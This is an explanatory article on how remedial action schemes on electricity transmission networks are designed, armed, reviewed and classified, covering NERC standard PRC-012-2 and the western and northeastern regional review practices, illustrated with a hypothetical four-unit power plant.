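# How Remedial Action Schemes and Special Protection Systems Are Validated Before Arming

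## What a remedial action scheme does and what arming means

A remedial action scheme is an automatic control on an electricity transmission network. It monitors the network for conditions that engineers have specified in advance, such as the loss of a particular line while power flows are high. When it detects them, it disconnects generators or customers, or reconfigures the network, often within a fraction of a second. An ordinary protective relay detects a short circuit on a line or transformer and opens the circuit breakers around it, while a remedial action scheme deals with what happens to the rest of the network afterwards.

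Henneberg and Erwin, in *NERC Standard PRC-012-2 Remedial Action Schemes*, listed 552 such schemes in North America, based mostly on 2013 figures, with just over half of them in the western grid. Utilities like them because they usually cost less than a new line or power plant and take less time to permit, design and build, according to the *Remedial Action Scheme Design Guide* (2022) from the Western Electricity Coordinating Council, which oversees reliability in that grid. But a scheme can shut down a power station without human action, and it may go years before a real event triggers it. Its owner therefore has to find most of its mistakes by other means before connecting it to a live breaker.

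### Why an operator is too slow

Power divides among the parallel paths of a network according to their electrical properties. When a breaker opens one path, the flow moves to the others almost at once. The remaining lines may have room for it under light load, but under heavy load the same outage can overload them or make generators unstable. Planners use the term "contingency" for the loss of a line, generator or other element that the network must withstand. Its severity depends on the power flows just before it.

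These problems develop at different speeds. An overloaded line heats up and sags, which can take minutes. Voltage can fail sooner. Heavily loaded lines absorb reactive power, the component of alternating-current power that supports voltage, and if the local supply runs short, the voltage may fall until it collapses. Loss of synchronism is usually the fastest. All the generators on an alternating-current network turn in step, and a turbine keeps driving its generator after a line is lost. If the remaining path cannot carry the energy away, the rotor speeds up and falls out of step with the rest.

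According to WECC, short-term stability problems can leave as little as a few cycles to respond (one cycle is about 17 milliseconds at 60 cycles per second), and usually less than a second. Slow voltage collapse may allow several seconds, and overheating up to several minutes. No operator can read an alarm, work out the remedy and open a breaker within a few cycles. The control centre's computer is also too slow. It typically collects readings from substations every two to four seconds, so sensing, deciding and acting together take at least four seconds. WECC would consider using it only for problems that allow 6 to 10 seconds or more.

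A hypothetical power plant has four 300 MW units and exports over two identical lines, each able to carry 700 MW. At full output, the plant sends out 1,200 MW, or 600 MW on each line. If one line trips, the other must carry all 1,200 MW, which is 500 MW over its limit. Tripping one unit would still leave 900 MW, but tripping two would leave 600 MW, which the line can carry. A scheme at this plant would monitor both lines and quickly trip two units if either line were lost at full output. The alternative is to limit the plant to 700 MW all year, giving up 500 MW of capacity to guard against an event that may be rare.

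Real schemes follow the same pattern. The Alberta grid operator, AESO, lists several in *Major WECC Remedial Action Schemes (RAS) Used in Standard PRC-004-WECC-AB1-1* (2026), though the content largely dates from 2007. One scheme disconnects about 200 MW of customers after the loss of the Serrano–Valley 500-kilovolt line in California. Another trips generation near Midway when any two of the three Midway–Vincent lines are lost. A third opens the lower-voltage line parallel to the Hayden–Gore Pass line when that line goes out. The gain from such schemes can be modest. *Use of Advanced Technologies to Support System Integrity Protection Schemes*, by Aminifar, Brancaccio and colleagues, reports a western voltage study in which modelling the schemes raised the point of collapse from 4,126 MW of transfer to 4,335 MW, about 5 per cent.

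### The chain of parts

A remedial action scheme must first detect the condition it responds to, such as an open line. The most common sensor for an open line is an auxiliary switch on the circuit breaker, a small contact that moves with the breaker. If a crew isolates a breaker for maintenance and then closes it, the contact indicates a closed breaker although no power can pass. Designers therefore add contacts on the isolating switches or a maintenance switch that corrects the logic, though someone can leave the maintenance switch in the wrong position. Low current is another sign of an open line, and it lets a relay at one end detect an opening at the other. The relay's setting must be above the small current that an energised, open-ended line still draws and below the lowest flow in normal service, but on some lines those two values are close together. When time is shortest, the scheme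 acts on the relay's trip command instead of waiting for the breaker to move, which saves one to five cycles.

The signal then goes to the logic, which uses the event and the current arming state to select an action. The logic can be a few wired relay contacts, though newer schemes mostly use programmable controllers or microprocessor relays. The four-unit plant needs little more than the rule "if either line is open and the scheme is armed, trip units 1 and 2". A large scheme may store a different action for each contingency at each of several loading levels.

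Sensors, logic and breakers are often at different sites, so the scheme depends on communication by optical fibre, microwave or signals sent along the power line. WECC asks that neither noise nor the loss of a channel cause a false operation. It prefers channels that the scheme's owner controls and treats leased telephone circuits as a last resort. At the far end, transfer-trip equipment receives the command and energises the breaker's trip coil. Commands may trip generators or load, reduce a generator's output, switch capacitors that support voltage, or connect a braking resistor that briefly absorbs surplus energy.

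Dispatchers, the operators in the control room, need to monitor whether the scheme is in service, whether it is armed and whether any part has failed, and readings a few seconds old are adequate for this. Engineers who reconstruct an operation afterwards need much more precisely timed records. WECC's guide calls for time stamps to one millisecond on the starting signal, the communication equipment and the tripping device.

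### In service and armed

A scheme is in service when its equipment is connected and available, but it must also be armed before it can act on a trigger. Many schemes are armed only when network conditions call for it. *Remedial Action Schemes* (2023), the text of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) reliability standard PRC-012-2, gives the example of a scheme that must be armed when the combined flow on two lines exceeds 500 MW. Below that level, losing a line would cause no harm that needs a remedy.

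Arming a scheme does not itself trip anything, because the scheme must still detect the critical condition before it acts. NERC's *Remedial Action Scheme Definition Development* (2014) distinguishes arming from manually starting an automatic switching sequence because the two can look much alike. In a manually started sequence, the operator has already made the decision and can carry out the steps by hand if the automation fails.

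With manual arming, a dispatcher arms or disarms the scheme on a recommendation from written procedures, the control-centre computer or the scheme's own logic. For such a scheme, "armed" and "in service" may mean the same thing. With automatic arming, the equipment compares measured flows, voltages or breaker positions with preset levels and arms or disarms itself, and the dispatcher sees the result. "Armed" and "in service" are then independent states. Some schemes have no separate arming step and react to sudden critical changes whatever the loading beforehand. WECC describes them as always armed.

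Aminifar and colleagues describe several San Diego Gas & Electric schemes whose readiness depends on which lines are in service. One is enabled while all the 500-kilovolt lines west of the Imperial Valley substation are in service, and it trips a calculated amount of generation if any of four such lines is lost. Four others are armed when one of those lines is out for planned work. If the remaining 500-kilovolt path then fails, they trip all the valley's generation in the California operator's area.

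Suppose the invented plant is producing 500 MW and a faulty contact reports an open line. An armed scheme would trip two units unnecessarily, while an unarmed one would ignore the signal. Now suppose the plant is producing 1,200 MW and the line really has opened, but the arming logic has misread the flow and left the scheme unarmed. The scheme then fails to trip units when it should. Because the arming function can cause both unnecessary trips and failures to trip, it needs as much scrutiny as the tripping function. Reviewers approve a scheme before it enters service, but the arming decision recurs every time flows cross the threshold, which must be set in advance using simulation studies.

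### Events, parameters and responses

WECC sorts schemes by what triggers them. An event-based scheme detects the outage or fault directly, for instance through breaker contacts, and takes the planned action. A parameter-based scheme infers the event from a sharp change in a measured quantity such as power or voltage angle, which helps when the breaker is far away. Both are open-loop controls, meaning they carry out an action chosen beforehand without waiting for the network's response. Many schemes combine the two.

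A response-based scheme measures how the network is behaving and adjusts its action to fit, often in steps. At the four-unit plant, it might trip one unit, measure the flow on the surviving line, and trip another if the overload persisted. This could keep the second unit running on a day when tripping one was enough. But measuring and repeating take time, and according to WECC's guide, such schemes are usually too slow to prevent instability after a severe disturbance.

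The fastest schemes cannot correct themselves, so validation must confirm that the studies done beforehand chose the right amount to trip. If those studies assumed the wrong network, an event-based scheme will take the wrong action even if it is built perfectly.

### Definition and names

Since April 2017, NERC has defined a remedial action scheme as "a scheme designed to detect predetermined System conditions and automatically take corrective actions". These actions include adjusting or tripping generation, tripping load and reconfiguring the network. Their purposes include keeping the network stable, keeping voltages and flows acceptable, limiting cascading failures and meeting NERC's standards. Because this wording would cover much of the equipment in a substation, the definition also lists fourteen exclusions.

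Some of these exclusions cover functions that already have their own rules. The definition excludes relays that only isolate a fault, and programmes that shed load through relays distributed around the network, each responding to low frequency or voltage at its own location. It includes centrally controlled load shedding triggered by low voltage. Automatic reclosing, which re-energises a line after a fault that may have been temporary, does not count by itself but does as part of a larger scheme that also trips generation. The definition also excludes ordinary generator controls, such as speed governors, and the manually started sequences already mentioned.

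The distinction is subtlest for subsynchronous resonance, an interaction between the network and a generator's shaft that can damage the shaft. A device that measures the oscillation directly is excluded, but equipment counts as a remedial action scheme if it trips the generator under a line configuration and loading that studies have shown to be dangerous, because it acts on a predetermined condition. Henneberg and Erwin point out that a device missing from the list of exclusions must still meet the definition to count as a scheme.

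The older name for a remedial action scheme is "special protection system." NERC's *Special Protection Systems (SPS) and Remedial Action Schemes (RAS)* (2013) found that the words "protection system" in that name made it unclear whether these schemes were a subset of ordinary protection systems, which NERC defines separately. The old definition was also broad enough to include voltage regulators. NERC kept "remedial action scheme" and reduced its entry for the older name to a cross-reference. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) prefers "system integrity protection scheme," a broader term that also covers the distributed load shedding that NERC excludes. ENTSO-E, the European network operators' association, has used "special protection scheme," as in its *Special Protection Schemes* (2012). Counts from different organizations may therefore include different kinds of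 schemes.

### Dependability and security

Dependability is the certainty that a scheme acts when it should, and security is the certainty that it does not act when it should not. Security in this sense is unrelated to cybersecurity. When the four-unit plant is at full output, a dependability failure leaves 1,200 MW on a line that can carry 700 MW. A security failure, or inadvertent operation, removes 600 MW of generation while both lines are healthy. This can be just as serious because the rest of the network must replace the lost power at once. WECC warns designers of large generation-tripping schemes against triggering automatic load shedding across the western grid.

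Improving one quality often worsens the other. Suppose each detection channel has a 1 per cent chance of missing a real line loss and a 1 per cent chance of mistaking a harmless disturbance for one, and that channels err independently. These figures are invented, but the pattern holds for any small probabilities.

| Arrangement | Misses a real line loss | Trips on a harmless disturbance |
|---|---|---|
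| One channel | 1% | 1% |
| Two channels, either can trip | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| Two channels, both must agree | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| Three channels, any two must agree | 0.03% | 0.03% |

Adding a second channel that can trip alone makes a miss a hundred times rarer but nearly doubles the false trips. Requiring both channels to agree does the opposite, making false trips a hundred times rarer but nearly doubling the misses. Two-out-of-three voting makes both errors rarer than with a single channel, but requires a third channel and a voting device. WECC describes large schemes with two complete sets of three controllers, each set voting separately. If either set can trip alone, the chance of a miss becomes tiny, but false trips double compared with one set, to about 0.06 per cent.

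The weak point is the assumption that channels fail independently. Three controllers with the same programming error will all vote for the wrong action, and channels that share a battery or a misleading breaker contact can fail together. Delays and arming levels also involve trade-offs. A short delay to confirm a signal improves security, but a stability problem may not leave time for it. A lower arming level protects against errors in the studies, but it keeps the scheme armed for more hours, during which a false signal can cause an unnecessary trip.

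### The parties

The scheme's owner designs, installs, tests and repairs it. NERC uses the term "RAS-entity" for any transmission owner, generator owner or distribution provider that owns all or part of a scheme. At the hypothetical plant, a transmission company might own the line sensors and the generating company the unit breakers, which would make both companies RAS-entities.

The reliability coordinator, the body with the widest operating view of a region, reviews the scheme and must approve it before it goes into service. NERC chose the reliability coordinator partly because that view helps it spot conflicts between neighbouring schemes, and partly because it is less likely than the owner or the planners to have a stake in the project. The planning coordinator studies the future network and re-evaluates each scheme at least every five years, because a new line or a growing town can invalidate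 the assumptions behind it.

Control room operators arm the manual schemes, watch the status of the automatic ones and respond when a part fails. If the scheme at the four-unit plant became unavailable, the operator would have the plant reduce its output to 700 MW, so that the loss of either line would no longer require remedial action.

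## What NERC's PRC-012-2 requires before and after a scheme enters service

In the United States, the owners of the scheme at the four-unit plant must satisfy PRC-012-2, NERC's standard for remedial action schemes, before they connect it and start exporting 1,200 MW. The standard took effect on 1 January 2021 and has nine requirements. R1 to R3 govern the review before a scheme enters service. R4 to R9 set out what the owners, the planning coordinator and the reliability coordinator must do for as long as the scheme exists.

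### Earlier standards and Order No. 837

NERC's reliability standards bind companies in the United States only once the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. In March 2007 FERC approved 83 of the 107 standards that NERC had filed, including two that required owners to document their schemes and report misoperations. FERC neither approved nor sent back three others, PRC-012-0, PRC-013-0 and PRC-014-0, which dealt with design review, a database and a five-yearly assessment. FERC's *Remedial Action Schemes Reliability Standard* (Order No. 837, 2017) describes these three as "fill-in-the-blank" standards. They left the review procedures to regional bodies, and NERC had not submitted any such procedures for FERC to judge.

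Henneberg and Erwin describe a second objection. The three standards gave every duty to the regional bodies, whose main job was to audit companies and enforce NERC's standards. A regional body that had approved a scheme might later have to audit the scheme's owner over it. The regions reviewed schemes anyway, but each used its own process, and several used their own definition of a scheme.

NERC formed a drafting team for PRC-012-2 in early 2014, and its board adopted the standard in May 2016. FERC approved it in September 2017, mainly because it brought all the duties into one continent-wide standard, assigned each duty to a suitable body and required a review before a scheme entered service.

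The Bonneville Power Administration, a federal agency that runs much of the north-western grid, asked for the new standard's four-month review limit to be cut to four weeks so that projects would not stall. It pointed out that western reviewers finished in two weeks. FERC preferred a single limit for the continent and noted that the parties could agree on a different schedule. MISO, the grid operator for much of the central United States, opposed approval of the standard. It expected trouble overseeing schemes that cross the boundaries between coordinators and wanted each scheme to need renewal every five years. FERC saw no reliability reason for a renewal rule, since the five-year evaluation already ends in a decision to keep, change or retire the scheme.

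A separate standard, TPL-001-4, sets out how well the network must perform after each kind of contingency, and planners may count on remedial action schemes to meet it. A group of grid operators asked FERC to confirm that planners can assume every scheme works as designed. FERC declined to interpret TPL-001-4 in that proceeding, though NERC's position was that planners do make this assumption. If NERC is right, PRC-012-2 is the main standard that requires an evaluation of what happens when a scheme fails.

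### The owners' file

Under R1, the owners must send the reliability coordinator information about a new scheme before placing it in service. At the four-unit plant, the transmission company and the generating company must both do this, but they can make one joint submission. NERC sets no minimum notice period. The owners must submit early enough to leave time for the review and any corrections to the design.

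Attachment 1 is a checklist of what goes into the file. It begins with maps and drawings that show where the scheme detects events, runs its logic and acts. Next, for the planning case, the owners list the contingencies the scheme covers, the conditions that arm it, the actions it takes and what would happen without it.

The owners support this case with a summary of their technical studies that lists the date of the work and the years, network conditions and contingencies they examined. They do not have to submit the full studies. NERC asks only for enough detail to convince the coordinator that the scheme is necessary and produces the claimed results.

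In the file, the owners must also describe what an inadvertent operation would do to the network and show that the scheme does not interfere with other schemes or with ordinary protection. NERC's example of interference is a scheme that reconfigures lines, which changes how much current flows into a short circuit and can make the settings of nearby relays unsuitable. The owners must also disclose future plans for the network, because reliability coordinators mostly deal with near-term operations and may not know about a new line planned beside the plant in four years.

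The last part covers the equipment, from sensors, batteries and communication channels to logic, settings and trip circuits. The owners explain how the scheme handles the failure of one component and how they will test the scheme. Shared devices need particular care because a microprocessor relay may run part of the scheme alongside ordinary line protection. NERC therefore asks how technicians isolate one function while they work on the other, and how the owners account for the scheme when they upgrade the relay's firmware.

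### The coordinator's review

R2 gives the reliability coordinator four full calendar months to review the file and reply in writing, unless the parties agree on another schedule. If "full" means that only whole months count, the period for a file received on 10 March runs from April through July, and the reply is due by 31 July, nearly five months after the file arrived.

The coordinator works from a second checklist, Attachment 2. It has to verify that the scheme's actions solve the problem, that they happen fast enough and that the arming conditions suit the purpose. It also checks that the logic matches each event with the right action, that the arming procedure is clear and that the design makes testing practical. The checklist is a minimum, so the coordinator can ask about anything else that affects reliability. It can also bring in outside experts, although they have no vote. NERC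 recommends a panel that covers planning, operations, protection, telecommunications and equipment.

Under R3, the owners must resolve every reliability issue the coordinator raises before the scheme enters service. Suppose the reviewer of the four-unit plant notices that the signals from both lines share one communication channel, so a single fault could stop the scheme from detecting an outage on either line. The owners might add a second channel or propose another backup, but the coordinator decides whether the solution is good enough. If a scheme crosses the boundary between two coordinators, both must approve it. NERC sets no deadline for settling such disputes, reasoning that the owners want the scheme running and the coordinator knows the risk of going without it.

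The reviewer's independence matters because a scheme often makes money for its owner. The invented plant gains 500 MW of exports without paying for a third line. Even honest engineers there may overlook a risk to another network. The reliability coordinator has no financial stake in those exports, and its wider view may let it see the effect on neighbouring networks.

The review is only partly independent, because the reliability coordinator judges the scheme largely on the owners' summary of their own studies. It may ask the planning coordinator for help, but the planning coordinator might have business ties to the project. NERC does not expect the reliability coordinator to have more information or ability than its normal role requires. In its 2017 cost estimate, FERC estimated that each reliability coordinator would spend 16 hours a year on engineering and 4 on record-keeping for R2. That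 figure covers paperwork and may leave out much of the actual review work, but if it is roughly right, few coordinators will rerun the owners' simulations.

### The western subcommittee

WECC's Remedial Action Scheme Review Subcommittee, which began as a task force in February 1985, reviewed and approved schemes in the western grid until PRC-012-2 took effect. Reliability coordinators now approve them, and WECC's *Remedial Action Scheme Review Subcommittee Charter*, approved in 2023, describes the subcommittee's job as assisting the coordinators. The subcommittee's members come from organisations that have schemes in the west, and their specialities range from telecommunications and relays to substation design.

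Not every western scheme goes before the panel. WECC's *Western Interconnection RAS Review* (2019) reserves the wider review for three situations:

- The scheme's hardware spans the areas of more than one reliability coordinator.
- An affected coordinator asks for the panel's help.
- A failure or wrong action could cost at least 300 MW of firm load or 1,000 MW of generation, or could push voltage or frequency in another coordinator's area past set limits.

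For a single contingency, one of those limits is a lasting voltage change of more than 5 per cent at any point in the other area.

The four-unit plant would probably qualify. An inadvertent operation would remove only 600 MW, which is under the threshold. But if the scheme failed to act and the overloaded second line then tripped, the system would lose all 1,200 MW.

The panel usually meets about three times a year, with extra meetings for urgent projects. WECC asks for the documents at least two weeks beforehand. Because the documents can reveal floor plans, network diagrams and incident response plans, two-thirds of the members present can vote to close the session. The panel tries to reach consensus and otherwise decides by majority, with one vote for each member organisation. Members who vote against an approval should explain why in the minutes.

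A panel of this kind offers practical experience that a single coordinator may lack. Its members are also peers, and many will later bring their own schemes to the panel. The charter does not require members to step aside when their employer's scheme comes up, although other WECC policies may cover this. The coordinator's power of approval provides some protection against leniency.

### Changes that send a scheme back for review

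Approval covers the scheme as the owners described it. If they later make a functional modification, R1 to R3 apply again, although the coordinator need only review the change. NERC counts five kinds of change as functional modifications:

- a change to the conditions or contingencies that the scheme monitors
- a change to the actions it takes
- a hardware change that goes beyond replacing like with like
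- a logic change that goes beyond correcting an existing error
- the addition or removal of redundancy

NERC illustrates the boundary with several cases:

| Change | New review? |
|---|---|
| Lower the arming level from 500 MW to 450 MW | No |
| Raise the trigger for shedding load from 1,000 to 1,100 amps | No |
| Replace an old relay with a similar one | No |
| Replace an old relay with a microprocessor relay, using only the old functions | No |
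| Replace an old relay with a microprocessor relay and add new logic | Yes |
| Monitor a third line after someone taps one of the original two | Yes |

The four-unit plant could easily end up with a tapped line. Suppose a new factory connects partway along one of the two export lines. The network now has three line sections instead of two, and the loss of any of them may still require a cut in generation. The owners must add sensors for the third section and change the logic that identifies the outage. The number of units to trip may also depend on which section is out. The coordinator has to review the scheme again, even though it might keep its name and most of its hardware.

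The exemption for settings is practical because owners might put off adjustments the network needed soon if every small change required a review lasting months. But it also covers some important settings, including the arming level. The coordinator checks the arming conditions during the first review, and afterwards the owners can change the arming level without another review, provided nothing else in the scheme changes. Lowering the level is usually cautious, but raising it leaves the scheme unarmed at flows where it was previously armed. NERC's example of the load-shedding trigger shows that the exemption extends to increases, so a mistaken one might last until the next planning evaluation.

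R1 also exempts corrections of logic errors, which lets an owner fix a dangerous mistake quickly. But a hurried correction can introduce a new mistake, and R1 does not require the owner to show the corrected logic to anyone outside the company.

Retiring a scheme requires a review. If the plant's owners built a third line and wanted to remove the scheme, they would have to explain why the network no longer needed it.

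### Evaluation, operations and repairs

Once the scheme is in service, R4 requires the planning coordinator to evaluate it at least once every five full calendar years. The coordinator checks whether the scheme still solves the problem it was built for, whether it works safely alongside other schemes and protection, and what would happen if it failed or operated inadvertently. The criteria for failure and inadvertent operation are lighter for "limited impact" schemes, whose failure cannot spread across the bulk network. The coordinator sends the results to the owners, the reliability coordinator and the affected planners.

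NERC chose the five-year evaluation interval to match similar intervals in its other standards and cites no failure data to support it. A network can change much faster than that. The standard permits, but does not require, the planning coordinator to evaluate a scheme early if a major change seems likely to affect it. Other checks partly make up for this in the west, where, according to WECC, most companies include their schemes in daily outage planning and in the software that continually simulates the next contingency.

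Under R5, whenever a scheme operates, or fails to operate when it should have, its owners have 120 full calendar days to analyse what happened, or longer if the coordinator agrees. They must establish whether the event justified the operation, whether the scheme responded as designed, whether its action solved the problem, and whether it did any harm. A scheme can respond as designed without solving the problem. For example, the plant's scheme might correctly detect a lost line and trip two units, yet leave the other line overloaded because the design was based on an outdated study.

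Henneberg and Erwin explain that some faults fall outside R5. If one of two redundant schemes does nothing but the other acts correctly and the network performs well, the event does not count as an incorrect operation. A failure to arm does not count either, unless the network also needed the scheme to act. So if the plant ran at 1,200 MW for a month with its scheme wrongly unarmed, and both lines stayed in service, R5 would not require an analysis, even though the month was as dangerous as one that ended in an overload. A careful owner would investigate anyway, and an operator who noticed the fault would presumably cut the plant's output, but a failure count based only on R5 reports would omit it.

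When an evaluation, an event or a test exposes a deficiency, R6 gives the owners six full calendar months to submit a corrective action plan listing the repairs and a timetable. R7 requires them to carry out the plan, keep it up to date and notify the coordinator when they finish. The reporting and planning periods run consecutively, so if the plant's scheme failed on 10 January, the owners could report the deficiency on 10 May and submit a plan on 30 November. A plan that involved a functional modification would then need its own review before the owners could put the new version into service.

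The standard sets no deadline for finishing the repairs, because the timetable is part of the plan. The owners' incentive to finish is financial, since the operator may restrict the network until they fix the scheme. In this case the plant might have to stay at 700 MW, and losing 500 MW of sales would give a generating company a strong reason to act. The incentive is probably weaker where the restriction costs someone other than the owner of the faulty part.

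R9 requires each reliability coordinator to update a database of schemes at least once every twelve full calendar months. Attachment 3 lists the minimum contents, including the scheme's owners, its purpose, the events that trigger it, the action it takes, and the dates of its latest approval and evaluation. For a scheme that trips load or generation, NERC recommends recording the maximum megawatts tripped. The entries need not include detailed settings, but they give a neighbouring company contact details for questions and enough information to see that a scheme might redirect power through its network. In the west, the review subcommittee maintains one shared database, and access is restricted because the contents are sensitive.

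### First deadlines and the position in 2026

Companies had more than three years to prepare. NERC's *Implementation Plan for PRC-012-2* (2015) set the standard's effective date as the first day of the first calendar quarter beginning at least 36 months after FERC's order took effect. The order took effect in late November 2017, so the standard took effect on 1 January 2021.

For schemes that already existed on that date, planning coordinators had 60 full calendar months, until the end of December 2025, to finish the first R4 evaluations. Owners have six full calendar years, until the end of December 2026, to finish the first functional tests under R8. For limited impact schemes, they have twelve years, until the end of 2032. Texas RE (2025), which enforces NERC's standards in Texas, gives matching dates of 1 January 2026 for the evaluations and 1 January 2027 for the six-year tests.

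For a newer scheme, the period for the first evaluation starts when the reliability coordinator approves the scheme. The implementation plan allows 60 full calendar months, while the notes to the standard allow five full calendar years, and the two can give different deadlines. For a scheme approved on 15 March 2024, counting whole months gives the end of March 2029, but counting whole years from January to December gives the end of December 2029. A cautious planning coordinator would use the earlier date.

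NERC grades breaches partly by how late the work is. An evaluation up to 30 days late falls in the lowest band, and one more than 90 days late falls in the severe band. An evaluation finished on time but missing two of its five required parts also falls in the severe band. For the first round of evaluations, the severe band for lateness began around the start of April 2026. NERC separately rates the risk that a breach of each requirement poses, and R8, the functional test, is the only one of the nine rated high.

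There is little public evidence of how the first round of evaluations went. Audit or enforcement findings about PRC-012-2 from 2025 and 2026 are hard to find, and the standard generates few public records. Owners do not have to send the coordinator the results of a successful test or an analysis that found no deficiency. A lack of published violations therefore does not show that planning coordinators finished their evaluations on time or did them well.

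The standard does not appear to have been changed or replaced since FERC approved it, and Texas RE still listed PRC-012-2 in November 2025. The British Columbia Utilities Commission adopted it in *Order R-6-25* (2025), extending it to a province that shares the western grid. The order also adopted TPL-001-5.1, a later version of the planning standard against which reviewers judge schemes. PRC-012-2 allows for later versions by referring to TPL-001-4 "or its successor".

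The standard may also apply to more generating companies now. According to PolicyRisk, an automated digest of US federal notices and so a weak source, requirements R1, R3 and R5 to R8 now apply to "Category 2" generator owners that are part of a scheme. These are mostly owners of wind, solar and battery plants too small for NERC's earlier registration rules. Many may have little experience with such schemes.

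### Documents and equipment

The review before service is an examination of documents. A coordinator can find a missing backup channel or a rule that trips the wrong unit, but not a wire connected to the wrong terminal, because the drawing shows the right one. R1 to R3 do not require the coordinator to visit the substation, and none of the nine requirements makes a successful test a condition of entering service. NERC clearly expects owners to test new equipment, since it asks them how they will test shared devices. A coordinator could insist on seeing the results, but the standard leaves that to the coordinator's judgement.

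The five-year evaluation does not close this gap, because NERC excludes the physical installation from it. NERC reasons that the coordinator confirmed the installation in the first review and that functional tests verify it afterwards. The planning coordinator therefore models the scheme as documented. If a technician at the four-unit plant leaves a trip circuit disconnected after maintenance, the model will still show two units tripping, and the planning coordinator can conclude that the scheme works.

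Dividing the work this way is reasonable because it matches planners' skill in simulating networks and technicians' skill in finding loose wires, but it means that a favourable evaluation depends on tests that may be years old. Monitoring equipment may raise an alarm if it covers the disconnected circuit. Otherwise the fault could go unnoticed until the next functional test, up to six years after the last one, or until a line trips at full output and the units keep running.

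## Classifying schemes by the consequences of their failure

Reviewers decide how much evidence to demand mainly by the harm a scheme's mistake could do, although complexity gives a scheme more ways to go wrong. A few relays with one rule can disconnect enough generation to disturb a whole grid, while a controller with dozens of inputs may only protect one valley from an overload. NERC lets "limited impact" schemes go twice as long as others between functional tests, regardless of their complexity. In 2013, it argued that sorting schemes by risk would let regulators relax requirements for those that can do little damage, such as how closely operators must monitor them or whether they must survive the failure of one part.

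### The western classes

WECC's *Procedure and Information Required for RAS Assessment*, the guideline for western reviews before PRC-012-2 took effect, sorts schemes into three classes. A "safety net" deals with extreme events, which are so severe that the planning standard does not require the network to come through them within normal limits. For any other scheme, the planner can simulate the critical contingency with the scheme doing nothing, and then check three things:

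- whether the network would violate WECC's planning criteria
- whether it could lose 300 MW or more of firm load
- whether it could lose 1,000 MW or more of generation

A scheme is a "wide area protection scheme" if any of the three answers is yes, and a "local area protection scheme" if all three are no. Despite the names, the definitions set no geographic limits.

The 300 MW figure comes from a federal form for reporting disturbances and from one of NERC's categories for analysing events. WECC chose 1,000 MW partly because it was half the upper limit of that category. It was also larger than any non-nuclear generating unit in the west, and no western scheme tripped nuclear units at the time. Both numbers are therefore conventions rather than stability limits, and losing 250 MW in a weak part of the grid may matter more than losing 400 MW in a strong one.

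The scheme at the four-unit plant is wide area because its failure could cause the loss of 1,200 MW of generation. If the plant had three units, it would lose 900 MW in the same failure. The scheme would then be local, even with almost identical sensors and logic, provided nothing else breached WECC's criteria.

An owner cannot lower a scheme's class by building it well. WECC tells the planner to ignore redundancy when assigning the class, even though two complete sets of equipment may make a total failure seem implausible. This is sensible because redundancy is part of the evidence that the harm will not happen and does not indicate how large the harm would be.

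The class determined how closely the western subcommittee reviewed a scheme. Wide area schemes got a detailed review, and safety nets got a slightly lighter one. A safety net that fails to act does not violate any planning rule, but its owner still had to show that one faulty component could not make it operate inadvertently and push the network outside its limits. For a local scheme, the subcommittee mainly checked that the owner had chosen the right class, and it could assign a different one. Until about 2011, it generally reviewed local schemes only when the owner asked or a misoperation drew attention to them. Local schemes still had to tolerate the failure of a single component, because the western classes did not change what NERC's standards required.

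These definitions have a gap because they separate local from wide area schemes only by what happens when a scheme fails to act. For example, if a scheme trips 1,100 MW of generation to relieve a minor overload, its failure might do little damage, which would make it local, yet its inadvertent operation would remove more than 1,000 MW from a healthy network. The subcommittee looked at inadvertent operation separately but did not use the result to set the class.

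### The northeastern types

The Northeast Power Coordinating Council (NPCC), which covers New York, New England and eastern Canada, set out three types of scheme in its Directory 7. A Type I scheme responds to contingencies that the network must withstand, and its failure or misoperation would have a "significant adverse impact" outside the local area. A Type II scheme could have the same impact but responds to extreme contingencies. A Type III scheme has no significant adverse impact outside the local area, whether it fails to act or acts wrongly.

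NPCC counts instability, an unacceptable dynamic response, tripped equipment, voltages or line loadings beyond emergency limits, and "unacceptable loss of load" as significant, but gives no megawatt figures. The local area is an electrically confined part of the network, or one that branches off from the rest, and it can be large where substations are sparse. These criteria leave more to judgement than the western thresholds do. Engineers could disagree about how much lost load is unacceptable, but they don't have to classify losses of 299 MW and 301 MW differently.

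Texas drew its line partly by action and ownership. Its Type 1 includes any scheme designed to alter generation output, which would take in the four-unit plant even if each unit produced only 10 MW. Type 2 is for schemes that have only local effects and use only their owner's equipment. NERC matched the three systems roughly as follows:

| West | Northeast | Texas |
|---|---|---|
| Wide area | Type I | Type 1 |
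| Safety net | Type II | No equivalent |
| Local area | Type III | Type 2 |

NPCC's members approved a revised Directory 7 in October 2025. *Summary of Changes to NPCC Regional Reliability Reference Directory # 7* (2025), from Ontario's grid operator, IESO, describes closer alignment with NERC's standards and new alarm requirements for the direct-current supply. It lists no change to the three scheme types, so they may still be in use.

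### NERC's limited impact class

In 2013 NERC proposed four types of its own. They separated schemes for ordinary planning events from schemes for extreme ones, and then divided each group by whether a failure or inadvertent operation would have a significant or a limited impact. An impact was significant if it included any of the following:

- the loss of 300 MW or more of load, not counting customers who lose supply simply because the faulted equipment served them
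- the loss of more generation than the largest single source in the interconnection
- a loss of synchronism between parts of the network that each contain more than one power plant
- oscillations that grow

A planner could apply these tests without a detailed study of how far a cascade might run.

PRC-012-2 kept only one division, between limited impact schemes and all others, and dropped the numerical thresholds. A scheme is limited impact if neither its failure nor its inadvertent operation can cause or contribute to cascading, uncontrolled separation, instability, voltage collapse or poorly damped oscillations on the bulk network. The owners propose the label and supply the studies, and the reliability coordinator decides. The scheme at the four-unit plant might qualify as limited impact, even though WECC would class it as wide area. Its owners would have to show that the western grid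 can lose 1,200 MW without any of these consequences.

NERC's examples include schemes that a literal reading of its definition would exclude. One centrally controlled scheme sheds load to save a contained area from voltage collapse. Another trips a generating unit before it falls out of step, where a failure would affect only that unit and the equipment directly connected to it. If either scheme failed, the network could suffer the voltage collapse or loss of synchronism that the definition rules out. NERC evidently means collapse or instability that spreads beyond a small area, so someone must again judge how small the area is.

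The label changes only some of an owner's duties:

| Duty | Limited impact | Other schemes |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before entering service | Yes | Yes |
| Five-year evaluation | Yes, including a check of the label | Yes |
| Network must still meet planning limits if one component fails when the scheme should act | No | Yes |
| Network must stay within set limits if one faulty component makes the scheme operate | No | Yes |
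| Longest interval between functional tests | 12 years | 6 years |
| Analysis of operations and correction of faults | Yes | Yes |

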